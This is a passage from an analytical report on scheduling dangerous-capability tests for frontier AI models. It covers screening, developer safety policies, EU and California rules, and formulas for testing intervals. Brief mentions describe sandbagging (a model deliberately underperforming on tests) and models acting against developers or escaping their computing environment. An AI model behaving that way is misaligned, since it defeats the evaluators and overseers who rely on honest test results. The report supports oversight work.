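Those savings leave out the work of measuring how difficult each question is, which researchers must do first. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* estimates that the savings make up for this work after about 70 models have taken the test. METR's whole series included only 33 models in January 2026, and few dangerous-capability tests are likely to be used on 70 models before they become too easy. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that new and safety-critical tests may not have a suitable bank of questions, and that some safety tests need to cover every topic.

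Adaptive testing could also miss a strength in a model whose abilities are uneven. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, cautions that the selected questions may no longer represent the whole test. If a computer chose questions to suit Claude Haiku 5.5's general ability, it might leave out the ones that revealed the model's strength in RNA prediction. Testers can guard against this by always including a few hard questions on each dangerous skill.

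Agent tests are harder to shorten, because they contain fewer tasks and the scaffold affects the scores. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that agents had solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rest still ranked agents reliably. Across the methods and conditions in the study, the best rankings put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

Predicting an agent's score on the full test was much harder. The best predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when researchers left out one agent at a time, but only 65% when they left out every agent that used a particular scaffold. Testers can therefore use the short test with some confidence to find out which of two models is stronger, but with less confidence to measure how far a model is from a threshold, which is usually the purpose of a baseline series. The method also fails if too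 few tasks are of medium difficulty. One scientific coding benchmark had only four, and a test of a dangerous ability that no model yet has would have none.

Testers can also stop an attempt when it seems certain to succeed or fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts the outcome of an agent's attempt from its early steps, and substantially reduced the number of steps and tokens on three benchmarks without much effect on success rates. The researchers checked the method on agents they hadn't used to build it. Still, a new model might recover from mistakes that earlier models never recovered from, and testers who stop its attempts early may miss the improvement they are looking for.

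Evaluators could also save money by sharing complete records of their tests, since companies, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same model on the same benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that if two groups used each result from the expensive tests, this would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. Sharing would save less on tests whose questions must stay secret.

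### A cheap test before an expensive one

For models believed to be safe, the largest saving may come from testing in two stages. Testers run a cheap, easier test on every model and give the full test only to those that pass it or come close. Flash-HELM, a version of HELM that uses less computing, similarly tests every model roughly and spends more computing only on the best ones. The research behind it found that evaluators could get nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. This approach suits tests of dangerous abilities because the highest scorers are also the models that most need a closer look.

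As an invented example, suppose developers release 1,000 models believed to be safe, but one is dangerous. A full test costs $100,000 and always catches the danger, so testing every model costs $100 million. A screening test costs $5,000. It flags 10% of safe models for the full test and has a 5% chance of missing the dangerous one.

Screening all the models costs $5 million, and fully testing the hundred or so that it flags costs about $10 million. The total is $15 million, a saving of $85 million. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the loss from a missed case:

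| Screening rule | Testing cost | Chance of a miss | Expected loss if a miss costs $1 billion | Expected loss if a miss costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening, full test for all | $100 million | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Flags 10% of safe models | $15 million | 5% | $50 million | $500 million |
| Flags 30% of safe models | $35 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $50 million |

If a missed model would cause $1 billion of harm, the stricter rule in the last row has the lowest total cost, at $40 million. If the harm would be $10 billion, the rule that flags only 10% of safe models has an expected loss several times what it saves. The stricter rule still costs less than testing everything, but only by $15 million. Tripling false alarms is worthwhile in both cases because it makes a miss ten times less likely.

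The weak point of screening is the chance of missing a dangerous model, which testers can't easily measure. To be 95% confident that this chance was below 0.5%, they would have to run the screening test on about 600 models known to be dangerous and catch every one, and nobody has that many. Testers could identify a very poor screening test by planting hidden abilities in harmless models, but hardly anyone could afford to do this 600 times.

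Testers have to rely mainly on a reason to think that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the easier screening task. Weak elicitation can undermine that reason, because a model with too few tokens or a poor scaffold may fail both tasks even if it could do them with better support. Testers can save money more safely by making the screening task short and easy, for example by showing the model where a software flaw is, than by cutting back on scaffolding or time.

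## How often and how thoroughly should such models be tested?

Giving every model a cheap test and only a few models a full one saves money, but someone still has to decide when to run each test. Company policies from 2023 and 2024 called for testing after a fixed increase in training compute or a fixed number of months. Developers have since dropped most of these fixed intervals and now rely more on noticing when a model has become more capable.

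### From fixed triggers to judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, committed the company to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required tests every three months, because better tools and further training can improve a model after its main training ends.

Anthropic combined the fourfold interval between tests with a safety buffer. It aimed to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model just misses triggering the warning, its effective compute will have grown fourfold by the next test. That leaves a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four), so training can continue while staff run the tests.

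Anthropic built part of this buffer into the scoring of its autonomy tests. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. A model that passed half of the tasks reached the warning threshold, and the company would then pause training if the next level of safeguards wasn't ready.

Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. These intervals were judgement calls, and they implied very different workloads. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

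Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month one to six months. It also divided testing into two stages. Staff would first run automated tests in the areas of concern and compare the model with the last one that was fully assessed. If it was less than fourfold ahead in effective compute, and less than six months' worth of improvements had accumulated, "no further testing [was] necessary". Otherwise, the model needed a full assessment, in which staff had to treat it as having crossed a threshold unless they could show it was far enough below.

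Anthropic had said that the longer interval would prevent rushed elicitation. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. In the same update, the company dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That uncertainty would normally be a reason to keep a generous buffer.

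Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The version that took effect on July 8 has no compute trigger and sets a schedule for reports, not tests. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these reports overlap with system cards but also assess overall risk. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any new public model that it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed.

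A Risk Report can describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. An ordinary model released just after that cutoff could therefore go about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. In practice, Anthropic does more than the policy requires and tests even its small models at release, as it did with Claude Haiku 5.5.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also dropped their numerical rules for how often to test in 2025. OpenAI's revised framework covers every new frontier model it plans to release. Minor updates and distilled models (small models trained on a larger one's outputs) are covered only if they show unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI also said it would use more automated tests, because models were improving faster without major new training runs. Google DeepMind now promises to test its most powerful models regularly.

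In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how clearly they committed to a testing schedule. Anthropic got 100% because its policy was the only one that named both a time interval and a compute interval, but it removed the compute interval when it rewrote the policy about two months later. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance. Seven of the twelve got 10% or less. The scores measure only written promises, so a company with a vague policy may still test often.

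### Noticing the jump

A rule that requires full tests only after a noticeable gain in ability is partly circular, because the tests are meant to find gains that nobody has noticed. The problem is worst for narrow skills. GLM-5.3 looked like a modest update to GLM-5.2, so under such a rule it might never have been given the full test that would reveal its large gain in exploit writing.

Companies say they notice gains in capability by measuring them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, describes how they do this. Staff first compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks, which takes days. If the comparison can't show that the model is safe enough, they test for particular skills that an attacker would otherwise lack. For models near a threshold, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The most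 demanding assessments simulate much of an attack, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless version of it with and without the model's help.

Some developers also track benchmark scores and prediction error during training. A large departure from the pattern of earlier model generations is a reason to test more thoroughly. So is an unexpectedly low score, which may come from a broken test or from sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model).

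This answers the objection well for models that get the light tests. But the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically skip these assessments for models expected to stay well below the frontier on broad measures. Some developers exempt every model trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless it is specialised, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences. The objection still applies to exempt models. The Forum acknowledges that two models can do equally well on general tests while one is better in a narrow area that matters for safety.

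Developers could answer most of the objection by running the light tests on every release and including at least one test of each dangerous skill. A short exploit-writing test would have been enough to flag GLM-5.3.

### What the law requires

European rules come closest to setting a schedule of light and full tests. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. The code requires, at a minimum, a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define themselves. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model and with what tools. If the results are worrying, the company must widen the assessment or begin a full one.

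Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe or safer, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must know of no difference between the two that is likely to increase the risk. Companies also don't need outside evaluators for a model that qualifies.

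Much depends on how a company reads those conditions. If it compared overall scores, it would judge a model like Haiku 5.5, whose one unusual strength is RNA prediction, to be about as safe as a larger model, but it might not if it compared each part of each test.

The exception for unchanged models is harder to defend, because people can get more out of an old model as tools and prompting methods improve. Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months for this reason, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The European code requires an update if a company has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds, but the company may never discover such a reason without a new test.

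California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, specifies how often large developers must report to the state, but not how often they must test their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation is unclear.

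The new law could discourage companies from making precise promises about testing. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline. Under the law, a company that did this might be fined, whereas it would be hard to show that a company was late if it had promised only to test "regularly". A legal minimum frequency for testing would remove this advantage of being vague, but Congress has not set one.

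### How much can ability grow between tests?

A testing interval is short enough if a model can't grow from the alert threshold to the capability threshold before the developer has found out and responded. If ability doubles at a steady rate, this means

*I* + *R* < *D* × log₂ *M*

Here *I* is the interval between tests, *R* is the time needed to run the tests and put safeguards in place, and *D* is the doubling time. *M* is the safety margin, the ability at the capability threshold divided by the ability at the alert threshold. The right side is the time ability takes to grow from the alert threshold to the capability threshold.

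Suppose the best model's time horizon is just below the alert threshold on the day of a test, so nobody acts. Over the six months before the next test, the horizon would grow 1.8-fold if it doubled every 7 months, METR's long-run figure, or 3.2-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months, the latest figure. To keep growth to 1.8-fold at the faster pace, testers would have to test about every 3.1 months. Anthropic's original three-month interval would therefore suit the current pace better than the six months that replaced it.

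The time needed to respond makes the difference larger. This table shows the longest safe interval for several margins and response times:

| Safety margin | Time to respond | Longest interval, doubling every 7 months | Longest interval, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 months | 5.0 months | 1.6 months |
| 2-fold | 4 months | 3.0 months | None is short enough |
| 4-fold | 2 months | 12.0 months | 5.2 months |
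| 4-fold | 4 months | 10.0 months | 3.2 months |

The doubling time falls by about half between the last two columns, but the interval in the first row falls by more than two-thirds, because the developer still needs two months to respond. In the second row, ability would outgrow the margin before the safeguards were ready even if the developer tested every day. The developer could fix this only by responding faster or lowering the alert threshold.

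If a developer promises to pause training until safeguards are ready, its safety margin has to cover less time. Anthropic's 2023 policy made this promise, so the margin only had to last while staff ran the tests. The current policy recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following those recommendations alone, because less careful competitors would then set the pace of development. The company can still choose to pause. If it doesn't, the margin also has to last while staff build the safeguards, which requires more frequent tests or a wider margin than before.

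The policy's example of ordinary progress is a ninefold rise in effective compute, presumably over a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, so the three-month deadline in the 2023 policy would have fallen twice before the compute trigger was reached. The remaining factor of 1.5 would have lasted 2.2 months. If progress were twice as fast, those periods would be 3.8 and 1.1 months. A single training run can be even faster. One that sets off the alarm after two months at a steady speed would use up a factor of 1.5 in one more month.

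### When a slower test is better

The formula assumes that testers measure ability correctly. If they underestimate it, the real margin is smaller than they think. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a low token limit alone made one model's time horizon look six times too short. If testers used such a limit and attackers didn't, the error would exceed a fourfold margin.

If ability doubles every 3.6 months, a test that finds only half of a model's true ability loses as much margin as testing 3.6 months late. Testing every three months instead of every six gains three months, but that gain disappears if the extra haste lowers the measured ability by about 44%. Poor elicitation has caused errors at least that large, so Anthropic's worry about haste was a serious reason to relax the schedule in 2024.

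Developers can now run automated tests within days and leave slower work, such as tests with human experts, on a longer schedule. They mostly have to choose between frequent and thorough testing when a policy requires every round to include the full set of tests.

Assuming a steady growth rate also ignores sudden jumps. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend. With a fourfold margin, two months to respond and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest safe interval between tests is 5.2 months. Allowing for a five-month jump would cut it to about six days. No company could run full tests that often, so companies have to guard against jumps by testing each new model before it is widely used. Testing on a fixed schedule is mainly useful for catching gradual improvements, including those from better tools.

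### Setting the alarm

Developers can use the same formula in reverse to choose an alert threshold. Suppose the capability threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, tests are run every three months, and the developer needs two months to respond. Ability can then grow for five months before safeguards are in place. If ability doubles every 7 months, it would grow 1.6-fold in that time, so the alert threshold should be about 24 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow 2.6-fold, and the threshold should be about 15 hours.

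The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November, so they would already have set off both alarms. At the current pace they would reach 40 hours in about two months, which leaves just enough time to respond. The 15-hour alarm should be lowered to between 6 and 7 hours if the human timings behind the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, as one check of METR's data suggests.

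Google DeepMind has used an alarm like this. In 2025 it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The company thought revised versions might reach that level within a few months. It sped up its work on safeguards and planned to test hacking ability more often.

The alarm worked, because Google DeepMind changed its schedule before it had to change its release decision. When the company tested Gemini 3 Pro later that year, the model had still not reached a critical level. The alarm may have gone off early, or the company may have set it with a generous margin. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company hasn't explained how large its safety buffer is.

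An alarm is also informative only once, because every later model that is at least as capable will set it off again. Testers then need another alarm closer to the critical level. Without one, they must either fully test every such model or ignore an alert they have come to expect.

### Testing before the company uses a model

Testing schedules based on public releases start too late for some risks. METR argues for earlier testing because a model could be stolen, misused by staff, or pursue unintended goals while working inside the company. Withdrawing a model from the public ends misuse by customers, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company stores the model. METR compares AI development to research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone makes a product.

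The companies partly agree. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that some abilities may be dangerous during development, including autonomous action, deception and anything that would attract a sophisticated thief. It argues that misuse by people with few resources usually requires a wide release, so developers can test for it later. This division is sensible. Developers should test early whether a model can break out of its computing environment, but if the model is well guarded, they can wait until shortly before release to test whether it helps novices with biology.

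Testing during training is harder than testing a finished model. A half-trained model hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that lets it follow instructions and use tools, so it may fail tasks that the finished version will pass. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore required some fine-tuning before the mid-training tests and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining gap in ability.

Anthropic's current policy requires less. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed, either by acting against the company's wishes or by automating research. At the current pace, time horizons grow by only about 21% in 30 days, so growth during the delay matters little. But the model may already be in use when the 30 days begin, and they begin only once the company itself has reached a conclusion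 about the risk.

Anthropic does some checking earlier than this. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes how the company reviews models before internal deployment. The limitations it lists for its risk assessment include the possibility that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November the company's chief executive went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. Two weeks is long enough for automated tests and for many of the tests of particular skills that the Forum describes, but much too short for a trial with human participants.

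### Which models should get the full test?

Suppose a developer releases one model a month. At some point a model gains a dangerous ability, and all later models keep it. If a full test always finds the ability, the choice of which models to test determines how long it goes unnoticed:

| Design | Full tests a year | Average delay before a full test finds the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of every model | 12 | None |
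| Full test of every fourth model | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Full test of a random quarter of models | About 3 | 3 months |
| Light test of every model, full test after an alert | Depends on the alerts | None if the light test detects it, but possibly never if not |
| Exemption for models believed to be safe | None for exempt models | Until the developer stops exempting them |

Full tests for every model look best in the table because it leaves out cost and haste. A team that needed two weeks for each full test would spend about half its time on them if a new model were released every month, even if some models hardly differed from the last one.

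Randomly selecting models, each with a 25% chance, takes twice as long on average to catch dangerous releases as testing every fourth model, because a run of untested models can last much longer than three. Random selection also has a 10% chance of missing eight dangerous releases in a row (0.75⁸). Its advantage is that nobody knows in advance which models will get the full test. That matters more to an outside evaluator than to a developer's own staff, who often know what is coming.

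The European code and the Forum's report both come close to a design in which every model gets light tests and an alert triggers full tests. The weakness of this design is that if the light test can't detect an ability in one model, it will probably miss it in the next model too, so a long series of passes would not be reassuring.

Random full tests are most useful for finding blind spots in the light test. If the developer also gave the full test to a random quarter of the models that the light test had cleared, it would find a persistent blind spot after three months on average. Without these tests, it might never find it. The extra testing would add at most about three full tests a year. The random tests wouldn't measure the blind spot precisely, since even if 20 in a row found no dangerous model, about 14% of cleared models could still be dangerous. But they would give the baseline series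 some full test results for ordinary models, which a developer that fully tests only suspicious models would never collect.

It makes sense to exempt a compressed copy of a fully tested model, but exempting a series of updates can let small changes add up untested. If each model is 10% better than the last and the developer exempts it for being so similar, ability will nearly double after seven updates without a full test. Anthropic's 2024 policy prevented this by comparing each model with the last fully assessed one, not with its immediate predecessor. Google DeepMind followed the same principle when it compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with the fully tested Gemini 3.7 Flash. The next update should also be compared with 3.7, unless 3.8 has had a full test by then.

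Trials with human participants are too slow for any of these designs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such trials periodically and applying the results to representative models. If a developer ran one every six months, models' time horizons could more than triple between trials at the current pace. The developer would need to give the same light tests to the model in each trial and to each new model after it, to judge how far the new model had advanced.
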